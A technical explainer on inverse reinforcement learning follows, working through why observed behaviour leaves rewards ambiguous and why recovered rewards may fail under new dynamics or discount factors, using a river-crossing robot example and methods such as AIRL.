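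An extreme choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s). With τ = 1, the robot's reward is −0.44 for setting off over the bridge, −1.04 for setting off down the road and 0 for arriving. This reward encodes only the robot's habits and no destination, but a robot with this reward still takes the bridge 65% of the time. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods implicitly make a similar choice, treating the expert as short-sighted.

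#### Why the noise helps

A perfect expert reveals which action is best, but not by how much. An optimal robot takes the bridge every time, whether it is better by 0.01 or by 100. A soft-optimal robot with τ = 1 takes the bridge 65% of the time if the bridge's advantage is 0.6 and 88% if it is 2, so the observer can calculate the advantage from the frequency.

At the river, the inequality therefore becomes an equation. The logarithm of the odds of taking the bridge, multiplied by τ, is 0.6, so

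0.08g + 0.02w = 0.6, that is, w = 30 − 4g.

This rules out the indifferent robot, which would take each route half the time. If the observer learns from another source that g = 10, then w must be −10, whereas with a perfect expert the same information would show only that w is at least −40. A robot with a reward of 10 for both the river and the goal would take the bridge 73% of the time. A few hundred trips are enough to distinguish 73% from 65% fairly reliably.

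Without that other source, the observer can only narrow the reward to a line of possibilities, which still includes g = 0 and w = 30. The robot acts in two states, the start and the halfway point, so the formula has two free numbers. If we assume that the robot earns nothing for setting off down the road, only one remains, which is the trade-off between g and w.

Noise also takes the expert into states that a perfect expert would avoid. A perfect robot never uses the road in dry weather, so an observer never sees what it would do there. A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability. Cao and colleagues point out that if every state is reachable from every other, an observer who watches such an expert for long enough will see every action in every state. The observer can then estimate both the policy and the dynamics by counting.

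This works best with a moderate amount of noise. With τ = 0.05, the robot would take the road about six times in a million trips, so an observer who saw only a few thousand trips would probably conclude that it never does. If τ were very high, the robot would choose almost at random, and the observer would need a great many trips to detect any preference. The extra information also depends on the behaviour model being right. For example, an observer who knew that g = 10 but wrongly assumed that τ = 2 would conclude that w = 20.

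### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng repeat Ng and Russell's statement that the reward is the most transferable definition of a task, and give it as their reason for learning a reward. They then prove that an apprentice can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's true reward.

They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = θ · φ(s), with unknown weights θ whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. Define a policy's feature expectations as

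μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ],

the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. The policy's value is then θ · μ(π). If the apprentice's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

|θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_E| ≤ ε

for every allowed θ. The apprentice doesn't need to know which weights are the expert's, because its policy does about as well under all of them.

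If a second robot copies one that always takes the bridge in dry weather, both earn 0.98g + 0.02w on average. This is true whether the first robot's reward function penalises the river or favours it, so the ambiguity that kept the observer from identifying the reward does not affect how well the imitator does.

To find a policy with the right feature expectations, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and solving for a policy:

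1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some random mixture of the policies it has found has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. To carry out the mixture, the apprentice picks one policy at the start, with suitable probabilities, and follows it throughout. The weights from step 2 are used only to find the next policy, and the guarantee holds even if they do not resemble the expert's. It also holds if the expert is not optimal, because the apprentice is compared only with what the expert achieves.

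The number of demonstrations that guarantees this result grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. A few regions had rewards, and moves failed 30% of the time. Their algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance. A simpler method needed far more. It copied the expert's action in squares where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere.

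Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, although a person chose the final policy from those it had generated. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned policy also stayed in the middle lane, and its discounted measure of collisions was 0.054, against the driver's 0.060. But the weights behind this policy included a small positive reward for collisions, even though the driver was meant to be indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but their theory does not guarantee this.

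This method can go wrong if the expert cares about something that no feature records, because the apprentice may ignore it. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error the features leave in the reward of any state, so the bound is reassuring only if that error is small. An apprentice whose features leave out pedestrians could match the driver in lane use and collisions with other cars and still endanger pedestrians.

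Maximum causal entropy IRL has a similar stopping point. Parr (2024) explains in *Learning From Observing Behavior* that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a closely related method adjusts the weights until the learned policy's feature counts match the expert's. So even a method that outputs a reward stops when the learned behaviour fits the expert's, and a good fit is not evidence that the reward is the expert's.

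Behavioural cloning does not use a reward. It treats the demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and trains a policy to predict those actions. Lecture slides by Cevher (2025) also give a guarantee for this method. If the candidate policies include the expert's, the bound on the cloned policy's loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The cloned policy is sure to resemble the expert's only in states that the expert visits.

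### When the reward itself is needed

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* compares the changes to a reward that leave the observed data the same with those that leave the observer's desired result the same. The ambiguity is not a problem if every change that preserves the data also preserves the result.

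Imitation is enough if a machine only needs to do what the expert does in the same environment. This may take many demonstrations, and a compact reward may reduce the number needed, but any reward that leads to the right behaviour is sufficient.

Copying a noisy expert also copies its noise. A copy of the robot that takes the bridge 65% of the time takes the road on the other 35% of trips, and each of these yields 0.6 less reward than the bridge would, an average loss of about 0.21 per trip. If the noise is error rather than something the robot values, an observer can do better by recovering a reward and computing the best policy for it, which is always to take the bridge. Any reward on the line w = 30 − 4g leads to this policy, since the bridge is better by 0.6 under all of them. In the same environment, a reward that is correct up to potential shaping works as well as the true one for this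 purpose.

Other uses require knowing more about the reward than behaviour in one environment can determine. Parr mentions optimising the same reward on different hardware and understanding why people act as they do. Cao and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, which holds that finding some reward that fits people's past behaviour is not enough to predict what they will do after conditions change. Skalse and Abate focus mainly on learning what a person really wants, and a reward that only reproduces the person's behaviour may be quite wrong for that purpose.

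An observer who wants to know whether the robot minds getting wet is in this position. A robot with g = 10 and w = −10 would keep away from the river if it could, while one with g = 0 and w = 30 would jump in. Both take the bridge on 65% of dry days, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching for longer.

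## Why a recovered reward can fail under new dynamics

When it rains, the robot's best route depends on how its reward treats getting wet. With its true reward, g = 10 and w = −10, the robot should take the road. With g = 0 and w = 30, which fits its dry-weather behaviour equally well, the wet bridge is worth 9 and the road is worth 0. An observer who recovered this second reward would send the robot over the wet bridge, which loses 5 under the true reward.

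Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a recovered reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the policy optimal for the recovered reward scores within ε of the best possible policy on the expert's true reward. A reward can explain the expert's behavior perfectly in one environment and still fall far short of this standard in others.

### Moving reward between outcomes

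Suppose the reward can depend on the whole transition, so that crossing the bridge safely earns x, falling off it earns y, and the road still ends with a reward of 10. The true values are x = 10 and y = −10, which average 9.6 in dry weather. If we replace both with 9.6, the same kind of averaging that misled the courier robot on thin ice, the expert's behaviour in dry weather doesn't change, whether it is a perfect maximiser or soft-optimal. In the rain, the bridge is still worth 9.6 under the new reward, so a robot that maximises this reward crosses the bridge and loses 5.

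This change is an example of successor redistribution, which alters how reward is spread over the possible next states but keeps its average. R1 and R2 differ by successor redistribution under dynamics P if, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s'|s,a) R1(s,a,s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) R2(s,a,s'), summed over s'.

The reward for a transition that never happens can change by any amount without affecting the average. If the dry bridge were perfectly safe, we could not infer the robot's penalty for falling from its behaviour.

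Giving both outcomes their average reward is only one possibility. Any rewards x and y for the two outcomes work if 0.98x + 0.02y = 9.6, which means y = 480 − 49x. In the rain, the bridge's expected reward is then 0.7x + 0.3y = 144 − 14x.

| Reward for crossing | Reward for falling | Bridge in dry weather | Bridge in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −59 | 9.6 | −10 |
| 10 | −10 | 9.6 | 4 |
| 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
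| 9 | 39 | 9.6 | 18 |

By choosing x, one can give the wet bridge any value at all without changing what the robot does in dry weather.

Skalse and Abate describe a case in which two such rewards become exact opposites. A robot can choose to move up, down, left or right on a grid whose edges wrap around. The ground is slippery, so a robot that chooses right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other choices work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. The other gives 2 for a diagonal step to the right and −1 for a straight one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On slippery ground, both rewards average 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down. On firm ground, where every move goes straight, the robot goes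 right under the first reward and left under the second.

### Why potential shaping can carry the old dynamics along

A reward recovered from a soft-optimal expert can fail to transfer to new dynamics. The expert's behaviour identifies its reward up to potential shaping, and potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. These two results do not guarantee transfer, because "potential shaping" means something different in each.

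For a reward on transitions, shaping depends on the next state that actually occurs, so its terms cancel along every trajectory, however likely that trajectory is. A reward on states and actions can't refer to the next state, so shaping adds an average instead:

γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s).

This average depends on the old dynamics. In the terms used above, it is potential shaping followed by successor redistribution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Cao and colleagues, define rewards over states and actions, so the shaping in their results is averaged in this way.

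We can show the difference in the river example by having the robot collect its reward one step later, when it leaves the goal or the river. The rewards of 10 and −10 then depend only on the state it leaves. This multiplies all values by 0.9, so the bridge is worth 8.64 in dry weather and 3.6 in rain, while the road is worth 8.1. The bridge is still the right choice in dry weather, and the road is still the right choice in rain. We now give the river a potential of −20 and every other state a potential of 0.

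With shaping on transitions, the robot loses 0.9 × 20 = 18 whenever it falls in and gains 20 one step later. Discounted to the time of the fall, that 20 is worth 18, so the two cancel in any weather.

With averaged shaping, the robot instead receives a penalty of 0.02 × 18 = 0.36 every time it sets off over the bridge, whether or not it falls. This penalty is exactly right in dry weather. In the rain it should rise to 0.3 × 18 = 5.4, but the reward function keeps it at 0.36. Leaving the river now gives a reward of −10 + 20 = 10, the same as leaving the goal, so the bridge is worth −0.36 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.64 in any weather, and a robot with this reward crosses in the rain.

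The ambiguity can include the negative of the true reward, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with an example that has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert's reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Whatever the expert does, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75. Since its actions have no effect, a soft-optimal expert takes each one half the time. An expert that received −1 in state 1 would do the same, so the true reward and its negative fit the behaviour equally well. They differ by averaged shaping, with a potential of 4.5 in state 0 and 6.5 in state 1.

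Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that, under new dynamics, an agent that maximises the negative reward loses about 4.81. This figure fits dynamics in which an agent can choose whether to stay in state 0 but can never leave state 1. At each step in state 0, an agent with the negative reward stays there with a probability of about 96%. If it starts in state 0, it collects about 5.9 under the true objective, which includes a bonus for randomness, when it could have collected 15.5. If it starts in state 1, it loses nothing, so the average loss over the two starting states is 4.81. The transition law printed in the paper instead gives the choice to an agent in state 1, which would make the loss only about 1.1.

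This expert's behavior revealed almost nothing about its reward, because none of its actions made any difference. The example therefore proves that a perfect fit to the expert's behavior is not enough for transfer, but we can conclude little from it about experts whose actions have consequences.

### The theorem about changed dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove a result that covers both kinds of expert. It applies to any behaviour model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ by successor redistribution under the old dynamics. If the new dynamics differ from the old for even one state and action, there are two rewards for which the model predicts the same behaviour in the old environment but which have different optimal policies in the new one. An observer who has only the old behaviour can't tell which of the two is the expert's.

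The proof generalises the table. Suppose the next-state probabilities have changed for some state and action. We want the rewards for the possible next states to average A under the old probabilities, which preserves the behaviour, and B under the new ones, where B can be any number. These two linear equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The action becomes optimal in the new environment if B is high enough, but not if B is low enough.

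Every model that predicts behaviour from action values meets the condition on the behaviour model, because the reward affects those values only through its average. This includes models of optimal and soft-optimal experts, and of Boltzmann-rational experts, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where Q is the ordinary action value. An agent that responds to something other than the average could fail to meet the condition. For instance, a robot that disliked risk would prefer a certain 9.6 to a gamble between 10 and −10 with the same average, so an observer could tell the two rewards apart from its behaviour.

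More demonstrations would not help, since the theorem assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly and has the right behaviour model. Under the same assumptions, Skalse and Abate show that a soft-optimal expert's behaviour reveals how its reward ranks all policies in the old environment, including the bad ones. So the observer can recover a reward that ranks every policy correctly in the old environment and still have no guarantee that it will work under new dynamics.

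#### How large the error can be

Two rewards with different optimal policies might still be nearly equivalent, if the policies differ only in an unimportant choice. To rule this out, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards in a given environment. They first remove everything that doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies there, namely potential shaping, successor redistribution and scale. They then take half the Euclidean distance between what remains. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. The distance limits how much an agent can lose by following one reward when the other is the true one. A large distance also means a large loss is possible.

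Their stronger theorem has the same conditions. However the expert behaves in the old environment, there are pairs of rewards that both explain its behaviour but whose distance under the new dynamics is arbitrarily close to 1.

In the river example, a reward of 1 for crossing the bridge and −49 for falling averages 0 in dry weather, so adding any multiple of it to the true reward doesn't change dry-weather behaviour. In the rain it averages −14, and a large enough multiple outweighs the true reward. The agent then avoids the bridge if the multiple is positive and takes it if the multiple is negative.

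Skalse and Abate also ask which rewards agree in every environment. Two rewards lead to the same preferences between all gambles over trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping on transitions and a positive scale factor. Ranking all policies the same way under all dynamics is a slightly weaker condition. For example, suppose only one action in one state ever gives a nonzero reward. One reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it leaves, and another gives 0.5 and 1. A policy's value is then the discounted number of times it takes that action, multiplied by a positive average reward, so both functions rank all policies the same way under any dynamics, even though they don't differ by shaping and scale.

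### A different discount factor

A recovered reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the discount factor changes. Potential shaping cancels only if the planner discounts at the same rate as the expert, because the factor γ in γΦ(s') − Φ(s) offsets the expert's discounting.

If the halfway point on the road has a potential of 20, then with γ = 0.9 the robot earns 18 for setting off and 10 − 20 = −10 for completing the road. The road is therefore worth 18 − 9 = 9, which is its true value. With γ = 0.8, the true value of the road falls to 8, but its value under the shaped reward is 18 − 8 = 10. The dry bridge is still worth 9.6, so a robot that plans with the shaped reward takes the road, although the bridge is actually worth 1.6 more.

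Skalse and Abate explain their theorem about discounting with the same layout, which has a direct route and one with an extra stop. If potential shaping under the old discount factor never changes the behaviour that a model predicts, then a reward inferred from behaviour under that factor is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies under any other. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state, because the agent then never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The quantitative result also extends to discounting, as rewards that fit the same behaviour can be almost opposites under the new factor.

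This result may matter more in practice than it seems to, because people who build reinforcement learning systems often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate point out that it can also be hard to work out afterwards which discount factor produced a given policy. Someone might recover a reward with γ = 0.99 and then plan with γ = 0.95 to save computation, without thinking of this as a new environment.

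### The same problem in economics

Economists call the model of a soft-optimal expert a dynamic discrete choice model. In John Rust's 1987 study, the expert was a maintenance manager deciding when to replace bus engines, and the randomness in his choices represented factors that he could see and the economist could not. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices alone do not determine the payoffs in such models, even if the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen factors.

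Economists get a single answer by adding a normalisation, such as setting the payoff of one option to zero in every state. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form, in which one picks an anchor policy and fixes the average immediate reward under that policy in each state. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as a soft-optimal expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. Hao and colleagues stress that the reward to be transferred is undefined until someone makes this choice.

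The choice of reward often looks like an accounting convention. Suppose a shopkeeper who closes down can sell the fittings for £100,000, but an economist sets this resale value to zero. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the model still predicts the same openings and closures if the economist also lowers the yearly profit by £10,000 and the cost of opening by £90,000. Together, these changes are averaged shaping with a potential of £100,000 for an open shop.

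Suppose the government pays every open shop £5,000 a year. The true and normalised payoffs give the same predicted response, because the subsidy raises both equally and, since the dynamics are unchanged, they still differ by shaping. Next suppose that fires start to destroy one open shop in ten each year. The owner now risks losing fittings worth £100,000, but the normalised model leaves out this loss. It therefore overstates the value of staying open by 0.9 × 0.1 × £100,000 = £9,000 a year and predicts too few closures.

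Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki (2014) analysed this kind of ambiguity for firms that enter and leave markets, and Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021) studied more generally which predictions it leaves unaffected. Predictions under changed transitions usually depend on the normalisation, but some others, such as the response to a fixed payment, do not. An economist who only wants to predict the effect of the subsidy can therefore do so even though the payoffs are unidentified.

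Better estimation doesn't remove the recovered reward's dependence on the normalisation. Hao and colleagues compare two ways of transferring a reward to an environment with different dynamics, discounting or randomness, as when recordings from a closed test track are used to guide a car on city streets. One method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, while the other solves both problems together. They prove that the joint method is less sensitive to errors made in the first environment, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment support this. But with unlimited data both methods converge on the same answer, which includes whatever the normalisation assumed.

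### Whether these are only worst cases

The theorems show that some of the rewards that fit are misleading, but not that a sensible observer would choose one. Some of the misleading rewards are absurd, and the smaller the change in the dynamics, the more absurd they have to be. If the probability of a safe crossing drops from 0.98 to 0.97, the bridge is still the better route, and a fitting reward wrongly favours the road only if its penalty for a fall is more than about 49. If the probability drops only to 0.979, the penalty has to exceed 578. An observer who knew that no reward was larger than 100 in magnitude could therefore plan safely for a bridge that is very slightly worse.

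Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward recovered from a single expert transfers to small enough changes in the dynamics, provided that rewards are defined on states and actions and limited in size. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, whose theorem covers even the smallest change but puts no limit on the rewards. The reward transfers for a reason close to the Simulation Lemma, applied to both the true reward and the recovered one. If the recovered reward gave the correct differences in value between policies before a small change, it still gives nearly correct differences afterwards.

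Rain is a sizable change, though, and the reward that gives 9.6 for either outcome comes from one of the most common assumptions in the field, that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

Skalse and Abate discuss a possible solution, which is to assume that the reward depends only on states and actions. Two different rewards of this form can't differ by successor redistribution alone, so their theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies. But the expert's reward must actually have this form, and even then averaged shaping remains possible. The robot with the 0.36 premium and the robot whose reward it was meant to reproduce both had rewards of this form. In earlier work, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that exact transfer to a full range of new dynamics requires the observer to know the reward up to a single constant.

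The problem with the discount factor can be avoided in a similar way. If the observer knows that the expert gets a reward for only one transition, such as the final move into the goal, no two candidate rewards differ by shaping. Skalse and Abate also consider observers who have expectations about the reward instead of certain knowledge. If the true reward is probably simple, and the method searches for a simple reward, the recovered one may be close to the truth with high probability. They leave a full analysis to later work, so how often recovered rewards fail in practice remains an empirical question.

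In the river example, an observer needs very little extra knowledge to choose the right route in the rain. Among the rewards that satisfy y = 480 − 49x, every one that gives less than 7.5 for a fall makes the robot take the road when it rains. An observer who assumes that falling into a river isn't rewarding will therefore choose correctly. But the robot's dry-weather behaviour doesn't support this assumption, which comes from general knowledge about rivers and robots.

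An algorithm without such knowledge must use some rule to choose among the candidates. Depending on its penalty λ, Ng and Russell's program can assign a reward of 10 to both the goal and the river, or 10 to the goal and 0 to the river. If both earn 10, the wet bridge is worth 10 and the road 9, so the robot crosses the bridge. If the river earns 0, the wet bridge is worth 7, and the robot takes the road. Both settings reproduce the dry-weather behaviour perfectly, so an engineer who tested only in dry weather would have no reason to prefer the one that works in the rain.

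## State-only rewards and other ways to narrow the candidates

An observer who can watch the expert in only one environment can still rule out some rewards by assuming something about their form, usually that the reward depends only on the state. Averaged shaping misled the robot in the rain because it included a penalty of 0.36 for setting off over the bridge, which reflected how often robots fell in dry weather. A state-only reward cannot encode this kind of fact about what an action used to do. It has no separate value for setting off over the bridge, and a penalty for being at the start would apply equally to both routes.

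### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called AIRL around this assumption. It trains a policy to behave like the expert while a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert:

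D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / [exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s)].

Here π(a|s) is the learner's current probability of taking the action, and f is the function to be learned. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and record the transitions.
2. Adjust f so that D is high for the expert's transitions and low for the learner's.
3. Set the learner's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s).
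4. Improve the learner's policy for this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the learner's choice of action, so the learner maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, like a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1.

Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so D is 1/2 everywhere and exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking the action. If f can be any function of state and action, the method therefore ends with f = log π(a|s), where π is now the expert's policy. As in the river example, this reward encodes only the expert's habits.

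To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. During training, h can represent whatever information the discriminator needs about how good the next state is. After training, one discards h and keeps g as the reward.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. This is a strict version of transferability that doesn't allow even small losses. They prove that g is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward r depends only on the state, the training environment is deterministic, and its states are linked in a way explained below.

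In a deterministic environment, the trained f equals the expert's advantage, the value of an action minus the value V of the state:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Moving everything that depends on s to one side gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left-hand side does not depend on s', so V − h must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, V − h is constant, so h is the value function plus a constant and g is the true reward plus a constant.

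The links matter, for example, when a robot has to move one square at a time on a chessboard. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. An extra reward for standing on white squares would not change the robot's behaviour, because it is on a white square every second step whatever it does. Given the same extra reward, a new robot that could stand still might stay on a white square forever. If the first robot had also been able to stand still, all the squares would have been linked, and its behaviour would have shown whether it earned the extra reward.

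The leftover constant is harmless only if it also applies after the episode ends. If the river robot earns an extra 1 for every step it takes before the end, the dry bridge is worth 9.6 + 1 = 10.6 and the road is worth 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9, so the robot switches to the road. Many programs give the end state a reward of zero by default. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) learns a reward for that state instead.

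Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds if the reward is defined on states and actions, as in their proof. But a reward on transitions can include shaping that depends on the actual next state, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics.

#### Why randomness weakens the guarantee

One of their theorems drops the requirement that the dynamics be deterministic, but its proof has a gap. With random dynamics, the expert's behaviour only shows that every action in a state leads to the same *average* potential, while the proof assumes that all the possible next states have the same potential.

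In the river example, two rewards that depend only on the state explain the dry-weather behaviour equally well but favour different routes in the rain. Suppose again that the robot collects its reward when it leaves the goal or the river, and that the potential is 10 at the goal, −40 in the river, 9 at the halfway point and 8.1 at the start. The average potential after setting off over the dry bridge is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9, the same as after setting off down the road, so the shaped reward also depends only on the state. Shaping changes the goal's reward from 10 to 0 and the river's from −10 to 30, and leaves all other rewards at zero.

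The two-state example in which a reward and its negative explain the same behaviour also meets Fu and colleagues' linking condition. The states are linked because chance can lead to either one, even though the expert can't influence which.

A state-only reward is determined up to a constant if the actions differ enough in where they lead. In each state, the average potential of the next state must be the same for every action. With 20 states and three actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 potentials. Equal potentials always satisfy them, and other solutions exist only if fewer than 19 of the equations are independent.

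Even when the expert's policy determines a single reward, that reward can be very hard to estimate. Suppose that in the two-state example one action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.74. The expert takes the second action 50.2% of the time if state 1 has a reward of 1, and 49.8% if it has a reward of −1. An observer would need to see nearly 200,000 choices to tell the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence.

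### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 for acting in one of the states. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its policy was optimal when they changed the dynamics. The version that let the reward depend on actions recovered the expert's advantage instead, and did only slightly better than random choice under the new dynamics. Because these environments were random, the result suggests that the state-only assumption can work without deterministic dynamics when the actions differ enough.

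In the first of two larger tests, the agent was a point that had to reach a goal in a maze. The expert went around a wall on the left, but the opening was moved to the right for the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led the agent to the goal consistently. With a state-action reward, the agent headed for the old opening, which was now blocked. An agent using a policy copied by GAIL, an imitation method that learns no reusable reward, did the same.

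The second test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. According to Arnob, this made the affected joints about 150 times harder to move. The table gives the average score over five runs for most of the methods Fu and colleagues compared.

| Source of the new policy | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
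| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but with the state-action reward it did not move forwards. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, is a weak comparison because it did badly on most tasks even when nothing changed. Comparing the two versions of AIRL gives better evidence because they differ mainly in what the reward can depend on.

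Still, 130.3 is well under half of 315.5. The recovered reward may have been inaccurate, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find the best policy for it. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Later tests and the rank condition

Several later studies reported poor transfer with AIRL. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it. PPO learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, while SAC also reuses older data. Reusing data reduces the number of new trials needed, but it can make training less stable while the reward is still changing. The paper therefore recommends PPO for recovering the reward and SAC for training a new policy on it.

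They tested this on five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one from the normal ant to the disabled one, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Over five random seeds, their combination came close to training on the true reward in every case. Rewards recovered with SAC transferred poorly, which counts against Arnob's approach because it recovers the reward with SAC. These results suggest that the gap in Fu and colleagues' ant test was at least partly a training problem.

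Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. They replace the linking condition with a requirement on the matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent rows. This condition holds when the expert, from any starting point, eventually settles into the same closed group of states. Zhang and colleagues call it necessary and sufficient for recovering a state-only reward up to a constant, as the discount factor approaches 1.

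But P averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't show how their effects differ. The robot at the river always ends up in the state that represents the end of the episode, so the condition holds there, yet the rewards for the goal and the river are undetermined. The condition also holds in the two-state example, where the actions have no effect. The proof takes an equation that must hold for each action separately and averages it over the actions, which loses the information that could identify the reward.

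Since an observer often doesn't know P, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a random P would meet the condition. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all lists of next-state probabilities as equally likely. They examine the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, and the number of nonzero values is the rank. One singular value is exactly 0, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. Adding barriers, as in a maze, moved some of the values further from 1.

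This is an unrealistic model of most environments. In a maze, one step leads to a neighbouring square, but in a large environment drawn from this distribution, one step can lead almost anywhere. With 900 states and each action's effects drawn independently, two actions in the same state would typically differ in average potential by only about 5% of the spread in potentials across states. The expert would have little control over where it went, and that is when we can learn least about a state-only reward from its behaviour.

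### When the expert cares about actions

The true reward may depend on the action as well as the state, even if the actions have large effects. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards for walking and running usually include a penalty for large actions, to save effort. A state-only reward leaves out this penalty.

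Fu and colleagues' results on imitation fit this objection. In a test where the environment stayed the same, AIRL scored 1,839.8 on a simulated running "cheetah" with a state-action reward, slightly more than the expert, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. On a swimming task, the two versions scored almost the same. So although the state-only assumption helps the reward transfer, on some tasks it makes the reward worse at explaining the original behaviour.

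The missing cost can also distort the rewards inferred for states. Suppose the river robot pays a toll of 2 to use the bridge. The dry bridge is then worth 7.6 and the road 9, so a soft-optimal robot usually takes the road. An observer who assumes a state-only reward, and knows that the goal is worth 10 and the halfway point is worth 0, would infer a reward of −110 for falling in the river. If engineers then made the bridge perfectly safe, it would be worth 10 under the inferred reward, so crossing it would seem best. But the toll reduces its true value to 8, so the road, at 9, would still be better.

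Qureshi and colleagues let the reward depend on both states and actions, and replace the free function h with an estimate of *empowerment*, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. They report better transfer than earlier methods on similar maze and ant tests. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to policies that choose among longer courses of action, and also reports rewards that transfer. Both results are empirical, and neither method removes the basic ambiguity for rewards that depend on actions.

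### Choosing for the worst case

An observer who won't assume a state-only reward can accept that many rewards fit and choose a policy that takes all of them into account. Most methods instead pick one reward from the feasible set, more or less arbitrarily, and plan as if it were the true one.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a cautious alternative. For each possible decision x, they work out the loss L(r,x) that it would cause if r were the true reward. They then choose

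the x that minimises the maximum of L(r,x) over all feasible rewards r.

If the true reward is in the feasible set, the loss cannot exceed this minimised maximum. The observer can calculate this bound without knowing the true reward, then decide whether to act or collect more evidence first.

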